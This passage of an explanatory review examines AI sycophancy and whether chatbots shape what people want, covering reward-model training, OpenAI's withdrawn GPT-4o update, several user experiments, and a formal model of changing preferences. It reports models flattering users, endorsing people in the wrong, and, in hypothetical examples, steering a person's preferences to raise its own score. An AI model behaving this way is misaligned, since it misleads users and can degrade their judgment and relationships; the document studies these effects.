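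Some of these signals come from people. In one common method, raters compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would pick. The reward model can score far more answers than anyone could read. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite earlier evidence that people comparing answers can favour those that agree with the user, even when they are no more truthful.

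A slight lean among raters can become a strong one in the assistant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters pick the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 60 percent of the time, and the more accurate of two equally agreeable answers 58 percent of the time. Reward models commonly turn such choices into scores with the formula

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

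By this formula, agreeing with the user is worth 0.41 points and being accurate is worth 0.32. One answer can earn both when the user is right, but when the user is wrong, an agreeable mistake scores about 0.08 points higher than a blunt correction. Raters who saw the two side by side would pick the mistake only about 52 percent of the time. But training favours whichever answer scores higher, so unless another signal counteracts this, the finished assistant could make the agreeable mistake nearly every time.

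Sycophancy can begin with a mild liking for flattery that people already have, since nobody in this example acquired the taste from using chatbots.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. By the company's own account, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

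In an early assessment, OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and others involved memory and fresher data. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not describe an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

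Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, and the company trusted the users' response. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that this was a mistake. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

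A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of an answer shortly after reading it. Someone whose assistant encourages them to send a furious email may approve of the answer at once and regret it days later. The episode shows that people give this kind of approval and that a company can mistake it for a sign of a better product. But the full release lasted only a few days, so we can learn very little from it about whether people's appetite for flattery grows.

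### Taking the side of people in the wrong

To find out how common this behaviour is, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 AI models 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done. They calculated

endorsement rate = answers that approve ÷ (answers that approve + answers that disapprove).

Overall, the models affirmed what users had done 49 percent more often than people did. On everyday requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's actions 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percent higher. (Both figures for the models appear to be percentage points, since the paper's graph shows differences from the human rate.) The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers had been judged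 by readers to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51 percent of them. One writer had left rubbish in a park that had no bins.

The formula leaves out answers without an explicit verdict, and the typical model gave one in only 885 of the 3,027 everyday requests. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted the other answers in different ways and report that models still endorsed people's actions much more than humans did. They tested the models between March and August 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

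Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people chatted with an AI model about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. After eight exchanges, the people who had talked to the affirming version

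- thought they were more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, or 25 percent
- were 10 percent less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour
- trusted the model more, by 8 percent for its competence and 9 percent for its morals
- said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions, by 13 percent.

In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger. They thought they were 62 percent more in the right in one experiment and 43 percent in the other, and were 28 and 21 percent less willing to make amends. Some people may find it easier to change their minds about a dispute they weren't involved in.

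A friendly tone made no detectable difference to these judgements, and neither did telling people that a human had written the reply. They trusted advice more when they thought it came from a human, but it influenced them about equally either way. So the model's agreement seems to have mattered more than its friendly tone.

### When an agreeable assistant draws people together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how talking to an ordinary chatbot affects people's choices. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to invest some money, and how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. Most decisions had real money at stake. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned to decide without a chat, talk to a chatbot designed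 to resemble ChatGPT, or talk to a version with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The conversations lasted about three minutes.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, and its replies were more agreeable than disagreeable, and more flattering than critical, in all 30 decisions. One might expect such a chatbot to push people further in the direction they already favoured. To measure this, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned towards a higher choice, such as giving more money, with people who leaned towards a lower one:

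gap = average choice of those leaning up − average choice of those leaning down.

Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people leaning up chose 0.113 standard deviations lower than they otherwise would have, and people leaning down chose 0.103 higher. So the gap changed by

−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216,

which means that it shrank by about a fifth.

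Most experts had not expected this result. The researchers described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3 percent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive people's choices further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the chatbot's replies being useful as well as agreeable. Someone who is leaning towards giving away most of their $3 has probably already thought of the reasons to be generous. If the chatbot lists three considerations and only one is a reason to keep the money, that may be the only one they hadn't thought of. Consistent with this, in decisions that had a correct answer, people's answers became more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. That would be surprising if the conversations had merely confused people and made their choices more random.

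The extra flattery still cancelled most of the ordinary chatbot's effect. With the extra instruction, supportive considerations rose to 77 percent of the total, and the gap was about the same as with no chat at all.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that approved of people with one that condemned them. The one-point difference they found could be because approval made people surer of themselves, condemnation made them less sure, or both. They acknowledge that they had no neutral group and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

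If neutrality feels like approval, an approving AI and a neutral one should have similar effects. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly this result in a side study of 1,099 people. One conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than one with a neutral AI did.

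The table sets out these comparisons. The size of the effect depends a good deal on what the agreeable assistant is up against.

| Study | Assistant | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Approves of the user's actions | AI that condemns them | People 25 percent surer they were right and 10 percent less willing to make amends |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, side study | Agrees with the user | Neutral AI | No detectable increase in blame or loss of perspective |
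| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chatbot | No AI | Gap between choices 0.22 standard deviations narrower |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Extra-agreeable chatbot | No AI | No detectable change in the gap |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Extra-agreeable chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | Gap about 0.18 standard deviations wider |

In the last row, which compares one AI with another, people who got more agreement ended up closer to where they had started, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' study. The two papers would conflict only if Cheng and colleagues had shown that people would be better off without AI advice, but their study had no group without AI, so it couldn't show that. Conlon and Schwardmann also mention a study of political attitudes in which standard models had no effect, while models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did.

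The tasks also differed, because someone describing a fight with a friend has past behaviour to defend, while someone deciding how much to pay for coffee does not. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm when people's identity or self-image is involved. But moral questions as such don't seem to explain the difference, because the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap about as much in moral decisions as in others. It seemed to widen the gap only in the coffee decision, and one such result among 30 decisions could easily be due to chance.

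The studies also measured different things. Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they felt and whether they intended to apologise, but nobody had to follow through. Their closest measure of behaviour was a letter to the other person, in which 75 percent of people apologised or admitted fault after disapproving replies and 50 percent did after approving ones. Conlon and Schwardmann mostly measured choices that people were paid for. But choices about money in an online study may not predict how people will treat a family member any better than what they say does.

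### How much agreement do people like?

These experiments also asked people what they thought of the assistants, which is closer to measuring taste. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred approval to condemnation, but this may not reflect a special fondness for flattery, since most people would rather not hear that their behaviour was morally unacceptable.

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of one OpenAI model. They left the first unchanged. They told the second, which they called "objective", to put accuracy first and to disagree respectfully where appropriate. They told the third to be gently sycophantic and the fourth to agree with users even when that meant contradicting the facts. When a user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective version still had the right answer at the end in 81.9 percent of cases, compared with 59.6 percent for the unchanged version, 44.7 percent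 for the gently sycophantic one and 8.7 percent for the fourth. On general knowledge questions without this pressure, all four did about equally well.

Two hundred people then discussed topics such as the four-day working week with one of the four versions. The objective version got the lowest ratings, scoring 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. It also rated lowest for respectfulness. But the sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one on any of these measures.

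Naveed and Fain call this an accuracy-approval gap. Accuracy and approval came from separate tests, and there is no correct answer about the four-day week, so the gap doesn't mean that people knowingly chose wrong answers. The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone. A version that disagreed just as often but more warmly might have earned better ratings.

The objective version's candour had little measurable benefit for the people who used it, at least on these tasks. They changed their opinions about as often as everyone else, although they lost confidence more often, in 13.9 percent of discussions compared with 3.6 percent for the ordinary version. In a second study, 198 people used one of the four versions to improve emails they had written. People with the objective version added about 15 words on average, and those with the gentle flatterer added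 about seven, but the quality of the final emails didn't detectably differ. (Another AI model graded them.)

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked extra flattery very slightly less. They rated the extra-agreeable chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one on five-point scales. About 65 percent of participants overall asked for the same chatbot again. That share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the extra-agreeable chatbot, a difference that could be due to chance. Using the newer of the experiment's two models instead of the older one had a larger effect, raising the share by about five points.

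These ratings suggest that approval rises as an assistant goes from critical to moderately agreeable, then levels off or dips. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current assistants may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best.

The amount of flattery people like best probably varies by subject. When Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal problems with sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. That may be because a person with a troubled relationship wants to feel understood, while someone working out a tax bill mainly wants the right number.

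Users also differ in how they respond to flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments collected from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Many users found the compliments irritating, and some wrote instructions to stop them. Others, including people who were isolated or coping with trauma, looked for affirmation and said that it helped. An average rating can therefore combine the responses of people who want the flattery removed with those of people who depend on it.

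### Do people recognise flattery?

People who prefer agreeable answers may want an honest opinion rather than flattery, and be mistaken about which assistant gave them one. Someone who believes they were right to shout at a courier, for example, will think an assistant that agrees with them has judged the case well.

There is some evidence that people often don't recognize when an AI is flattering them. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the model "objective", "fair" or "honest", and according to the preprint, they did so about equally often whether or not it had approved of them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners worked on technical problems with a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and most didn't notice how the sycophancy affected the answers. One who did see a difference thought it might be due to how they had phrased their questions. Another participant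 had a mistaken theory about why their model was failing. They still believed it after the less sycophantic chatbot disagreed, so they rated that chatbot as unreliable.

That rating was a mistaken judgement about accuracy. If a company trained a model on it, the model would learn to agree with people who are wrong, even though this person wanted correct answers.

In the terms used earlier, the difference is between beliefs and tastes. Researchers could test it by letting people try both kinds of assistant, telling half of them how each assistant had been instructed, and then asking everyone to choose one. Once told, people who had wanted an honest opinion should switch to the blunter assistant, while people who enjoy praise for its own sake should stay with the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a human, but people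 couldn't learn from this that the reply would take their side whatever they had done.

### Has the liking grown with use?

The bliss point helps show what it would mean for flattering AI to create a taste for flattery. Let s be how agreeable an assistant is on a scale from 0 to 10, and let b be the bliss point, the level its users like best. A company that follows its users' ratings will eventually set s equal to b. If using the assistant doesn't change b, and users like 4 best, the company will settle on 4.

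But suppose that people get used to what they hear, so that

b = 4 + 0.5 × s.

In this example, someone who had never used an assistant would most like a flattery level of 4. The company releases a version at 4, and after a while its users prefer 6. It releases a version at 6, and they come to prefer 7. The process levels off at 8, twice the starting level. At every stage, the company can truthfully say it is giving people what they want.

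If this were happening, we might expect successive models to become more agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. All raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no clear trend since 2024. This counts against a rapid spiral, though companies may be limiting sycophancy on purpose. After withdrawing its update, for example, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks.

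We might also expect heavy users of AI to like flattery more than other people do. Cheng and colleagues recorded how much their participants used AI, and found no sign that heavier use changed how sycophancy affected people's trust in the model or their wish to return to it. But an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest difference. Heavy users also weren't chosen at random, so people who dislike flattery may have given up on chatbots early or learned to see through it.

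Some users report the habit that Ahmed described. In the Reddit study, which he co-wrote, about 1.4 percent of the discussion concerned addiction, and some people compared their need for ChatGPT's validation to an addiction. These are rough keyword counts from a forum where people go to talk about ChatGPT. Others on the forum said the users at greatest risk were isolated or had long gone without validation. Such a person may have wanted affirmation for years before finding a reliable source of it, and may still come to need more.

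Conlon and Schwardmann take the small dislike of extra flattery as a sign that companies have already adjusted their models to suit users, but it could equally mean that users have adjusted to the models. By 2026, many of the people in these experiments had been talking to chatbots for years. Someone who is used to ChatGPT's manner may find a plainer assistant cold and a gushing one embarrassing, so their preferred amount of flattery would appear to be whatever existing products already provide.

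Flattering AI meets a taste for moderate validation that people bring with them to the experiment. A single-session study can't show whether they had that taste before they first used a chatbot, or whether another month of agreeable answers would strengthen it. To find out, researchers have to give randomly chosen groups different assistants for weeks and then offer everyone the same choice.

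## What do weeks of conversation with AI do to what people want?

People who talk to a chatbot every evening probably already liked the idea more than other people did. As with phones and search engines, researchers can deal with this by assigning assistants to people at random. A trial lasting several weeks also allows time for a habit to form or a reference point to move, which a single conversation does not.

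Trials in which people talk with AI for weeks are the closest available test of whether AI shapes preferences, but they rarely compare AI use with a life without AI. Most compare one assistant with another, and many participants had used AI before they joined. In the largest trial, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year.

### Liking and wanting

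Psychologists who study addiction distinguish *liking*, the enjoyment of an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually rise and fall together, but one can change without the other, as when someone opens an app every night but enjoys it less each month.

A company can easily confuse liking an assistant with wanting to use it, because a thumbs-up mostly measures liking and a return visit mostly measures wanting. Comparing the two also helps to separate learning from habit. Someone who learns that an assistant is better than they expected should enjoy it more and want it more. If they want it more but enjoy it less, habit or attachment is a more likely explanation.

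### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 UK adults to chat with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used an open model, Llama 3.1, so that they could adjust its manner by changing the numbers it computes as it processes text. Using thousands of pairs of warm and cold replies, they found a pattern of numbers that made warm replies more likely. Adding the pattern made the chatbot "relationship-seeking": it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the chatbot formal and distant.

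Each participant got one of five settings at random, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with the unadjusted model at 0. Random assignment also determined whether people talked about their personal lives or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

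After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to four points. One might conclude that people got tired of warmth, but that accounts for only about half of the change. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the last, the gap therefore narrowed by

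(0.17 + 0.19) × 19 ≈ 7 points,

and slightly more than half of that came from people warming to the cold versions.

People liked the chatbot most at a moderate warmth setting of +0.5, and liked the warmest setting less. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 would sit at about +0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the peak. Memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, although they clearly noticed the memory.

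The table shows the results on wanting and health. The first five rows compare randomly assigned groups, so the differences are causal. The last three rows show only associations.

| Result | Size | What the comparison rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6 points higher (out of 100) with warm chatbots than with cold ones | Lottery |
| Stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 6 points higher with warm chatbots than with cold ones | Lottery |
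| The same likelihood, by topic | 7.5 points higher after personal topics than after policy | Lottery |
| Emotional and social health | No detectable difference between warm and cold chatbots | Lottery |
| Emotional health, by topic | 0.06 standard deviations lower after personal topics than after policy | Lottery |
| Staying to say goodbye to the chatbot | Odds twice as high after a month as after one session | Two separate studies |
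| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship, by length of use | Higher after a month than after one session | Two separate studies |
| Sadness and later demand | People who were sadder at parting were more likely to plan on AI companionship | The same people's answers to two questions |

The second row is some of the best evidence so far that the AI people use can change what they want. Everyone answered the same question about AI companionship in general, so they weren't just rating different products. A single session with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on people's answers a month later. But the comparison group used a cold chatbot for a month, which may have put some of them off AI companionship, so the comparison can't show that a warm chatbot raised anyone's interest above what it would have been with no chatbot.

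The sadness measure, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, also rose during the month, by about two points a week on average and slightly faster with the warm chatbots. This is their main evidence that wanting grew while liking faded. However, most of the rise came in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good. Participants were rating the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", so some of the increase may reflect sadness about the permanent ending rather than attachment that grew over the month.

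The same problem affects the researchers' attempt to find the pattern in individuals. They classed 23 percent of participants as showing signs of dependency because these people's sadness had risen while their liking had fallen. The classification used only the direction of each trend, so a slight fall in liking and a little sadness at the end could put someone in this group. Comparing the chatbots is more reliable because everyone went through the same final week. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 given a warm chatbot and personal topics instead of a cold one and policy.

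The researchers also looked for a sign of attachment in people's behavior. At the end of the month, participants could leave at once or spend some unpaid time saying goodbye, and 44 percent stayed. People with warm chatbots stayed about as often as people with cold ones, partly because many people with the coldest chatbots also said goodbye.

The last row of the table matters most for the idea of a feedback loop, in which today's AI creates demand for more of the same. The link between sadness and later plans fits that idea, but it would also appear if lonelier participants both missed the chatbot more and were more inclined to look for another.

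Warm chatbots slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month, and there was no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. It is also unclear whether the friendliness or the sycophancy mattered, because the adjustment that made the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic.

### Three weeks of being agreed with

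Ibrahim and colleagues kept the chatbot's tone the same and varied how far it took the user's side. In the longest of their five studies, they assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which users might be making a mistake, so agreeing with them could do harm. They made the neutral version remove validating phrases from its replies, which probably left it less agreeable than an ordinary assistant.

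Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to close friends and family. They still favoured friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one.

The two groups were answering about different chatbots, so the gap between them doesn't show that what people want changed. If everyone had always liked to feel supported and nobody's tastes had shifted, the people with the supportive chatbot would still be keener to go back to it. The gap also appeared early and then persisted, while a habit or a rising taste for agreement should have made it grow. To test for shaping, the researchers would have had to give everybody the same chatbot in a fourth week and ask again.

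The other main result is harder to explain in this way, because it concerns people rather than chatbots. Participants with the sycophantic version spent as much time with others as those with the neutral version, but were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of seven compared with 5.70. The participants without AI did not fill in the weekly surveys, so this too is a comparison between two kinds of chatbot. The measure was also exploratory, and the result needs repeating.

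### A higher standard for feeling understood

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless agreement raises the reference point by which people judge each other. A friend who interrupts, or who asks whether the user might be partly to blame, now compares badly with a chatbot that never does either, even though the friend is as understanding as before.

Three of their shorter studies prepare the ground for this idea:

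- In the first, 228 people rated what they look for when they need advice. They wanted understanding and validation much more from people close to them than from AI, and practical information about equally from both.
- In the second, 391 people talked to a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one scored higher on understanding and validation but not on information, so it supplied what people say they want from friends.
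- In the third, 592 people had one such conversation and then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. After the sycophantic version, they expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (by 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough.

In the three-week study, people with the neutral chatbot felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic one, the difference was only 0.13. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the fall in social satisfaction was due to this narrower gap. The method multiplies two numbers: how much the sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap, and how much satisfaction falls when the gap is one point narrower. The published results imply roughly

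0.43 × 0.18 ≈ 0.08 points,

or 41 percent of the 0.19-point difference in satisfaction. The rest was no longer statistically significant once they took the gap into account, but that doesn't mean it was zero.

The lottery supports only the first of these numbers. The second comes from comparing people whose gaps differ for many reasons. Someone who has had a bad week with their partner will feel less understood by people, which narrows the gap, and will also be less satisfied with their social life. That would produce the same link even if nobody's standards had changed. Feeling understood by the chatbot did not by itself explain the drop in satisfaction. The researchers take this as a sign that comparison with humans is what matters, but it could also mean that the link comes mostly from how understood people feel by other humans.

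The shares in such an analysis also overlap. For the preference about where to seek advice, the researchers attribute 59 percent of the effect to feeling understood, 48 percent to finding the conversations helpful and 34 percent to feeling good, a total of 141 percent.

A higher standard for feeling understood should also make people feel less understood by their friends and family, but the study found no detectable change in that. The mechanism is therefore plausible but unproven. An easy and more direct test would be to have everyone talk to the same trained listener after the three weeks. If those who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt less understood than the other participants did, their standard would have risen.

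In the fifth study, 500 people chose among three assistants, and just over half picked the sycophantic one. Most of them said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They had exchanged only three rounds of messages with each assistant. Since the appeal of Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots faded within a month, first impressions may overstate how much people will like an agreeable assistant later.

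### Does talking to AI make people choose AI?

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, came closer to offering everyone the same choice. In two experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a stranger. They then talked for five minutes with one or the other, assigned at random regardless of their preference. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person.

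The researchers conclude that such choices are path-dependent, meaning that each experience makes people more likely to repeat it. But about two-thirds of participants had already preferred the AI before the conversations, so the group that talked to it hardly moved. Most of the difference seems to come from people who were given a human and found that they didn't mind. This all looks like learning, since people rated their human partners as much less judgemental than they had expected, and those who talked to the AI found it more supportive than expected.

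Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Their preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. This is the most direct evidence that weeks of use can change whom people want to talk to. The trial assigned topics at random, but participants partly controlled how personal their conversations became.

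Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported other results from the same trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants had to chat for at least five minutes a day, and they averaged 5.3 minutes, with little change over the four weeks. If using the chatbot had made people want to use it more, we would expect that time to have increased. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialising slightly less. The trial had no group that used no AI, so the time of year could explain both changes. Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this is only a correlation, and it may arise because lonely people use chatbots more.

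Longer observational studies have the same weakness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service offering AI companions, and found that sustained use predicted lower well-being. Only 439 answered the second survey about a year later, and the users had chosen the service themselves rather than being assigned to it.

### Trials with null or beneficial results

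A chatbot's memory seems to have little effect on how people feel about it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. They were randomly assigned a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a profile of them based on a survey, or one that had no information about them. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day, at the same rate. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory did not make the chatbot more appealing, but it led people to see it slightly more as a friend and less as a tool (by three points out of 100). Neither trial lasted long enough to test the effect of years of accumulated memories.

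Personalisation did make one unexpected difference, to how comfortable people felt asking others for advice. After the five days, their comfort had fallen if their chatbot had no information or only memories, but not if it had a survey profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot which draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. This explanation is a guess, and because the study had no group that went without AI, the fall in comfort could have some other cause.

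Some trials have found benefits. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which college students given a companion app designed for wellness had better emotional and general well-being than students without it. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. But the review also cites an experiment in which texting a randomly chosen student every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, though the students had briefly met face to face first, which may have helped. A chatbot can therefore reduce loneliness, but by less than the human company it might replace.

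### Small effects from small doses

The average effects in these trials are small, but a few people could still have changed a lot. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that their main effects were stronger among people with weak social ties, which makes such large individual changes a little less likely in their study.

Researchers also paid people to talk with AI for only a few minutes a day, often about topics from a list. This gives a fair estimate of how a little AI use affects a fairly typical adult, but the results may not apply to someone who seeks out an AI companion and talks to it for hours. Such a person might respond more strongly, or might already have changed before the study began.

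Nearly all the evidence about what people want is self-reported. A participant who has just spent a month with a friendly chatbot may overstate their interest in having another, and hardly any of the trials measured what people did next. Neither Kirk and colleagues' month-long study of daily use nor the three-week sycophancy study followed people after the conversations ended, so we don't know whether the changes lasted or whether anyone went on to find an AI companion.

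### What happens when the chatbot goes away

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or social health. Four weeks after the study, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered (22 percent) said they had kept using it, while 40 of 65 word-game players (62 percent) said they had kept playing. Only six of the chatbot users described their use as ongoing.

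This counts against the idea that companion chatbots quickly hook most people who try them. They may still create some demand, because 22 percent could be more than the share who would have used Replika without the study. A chatbot that one in ten people keep using could also matter a great deal if millions try it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead took AI away from people. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked 36 services in their browsers. Most used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than company, but those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally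 have got from ChatGPT.

Before the study, these people might have said they preferred to ask the chatbot, and their behaviour would have been consistent with that. The result suggests that the convenience had displaced something that benefited them without their noticing. However, the comparison could have been distorted because they knew which group they were in, and because 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group.

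Two weeks after the ban ended, the people who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely than the others. They also reported using AI less, as one would expect if the break had weakened a habit. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in actual use was small and could have been due to chance. Either the records covered too few people to detect a modest change, or people's estimates of their ChatGPT use had changed more than the use itself.

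## Which preferences should a system serve once use has changed them?

Even if a trial established that a year with an AI assistant had changed what people want, the company behind the assistant would still have to choose between serving their old preferences and their new ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a woman called Alice. She has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and help her order fast food.

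Refusing the order would overrule an adult's decision about her own dinner, but if the assistant places it, her earlier request has no effect in exactly the kind of situation she made it for.

The choice is harder if the assistant helped to change Alice's mind. In a second version of the story, engineers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, she goes back to fast food, and she is truly content. The Alice who first asked for help would be horrified. We can't tell whether the assistant served her well just by asking the contented Alice, because the first Alice would object to that contentment.

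### A model in which preferences can change

Engineers often describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities of what each action leads to, and one reward function that scores the results. The reward function stands for what people want, and it never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change, and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

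- S, the possible states of the outside world, such as what Alice has in her fridge
- Θ, the possible states of mind of the person, each written θ
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′, given where both are now and what the system does
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to action a when it takes the world from s to s′.

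The preferences a person has in one state of mind can be used to score any moment, including moments when they are in another state of mind. Health-conscious Alice can score the burger that contented Alice eats, and the two may disagree. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no plan is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. To train a system for such a situation, somebody has to decide which state of mind's scores count.

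A state of mind here includes beliefs and moods as well as tastes. Ideally, someone who has just learned a fact or eaten a large breakfast wouldn't count as having new preferences. But Carroll and colleagues doubt that engineers' methods for learning preferences can reliably distinguish changes like these from changes in preference.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If it stops, he goes back to his original state of mind. The two Bobs score the system's actions like this:

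| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

One might think a system should maximise Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. The first conspiracy theory then scores −100, because original Bob is the one who sees it. Each later one scores 100, because by then he has changed. Over n steps, showing them every time earns

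−100 + 100 × (n − 1),

and doing nothing earns 10 × n.

| Steps | Show conspiracy theories every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over any horizon longer than two steps, the best plan is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. His dislike of the change lowers the system's score only once, while his new enthusiasm keeps raising it for as long as it lasts. The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple setting with two states of mind, where the change can't be reversed, the best plan over a long enough horizon is always to make the change if people would be more satisfied on average after it than they could ever have been before it.

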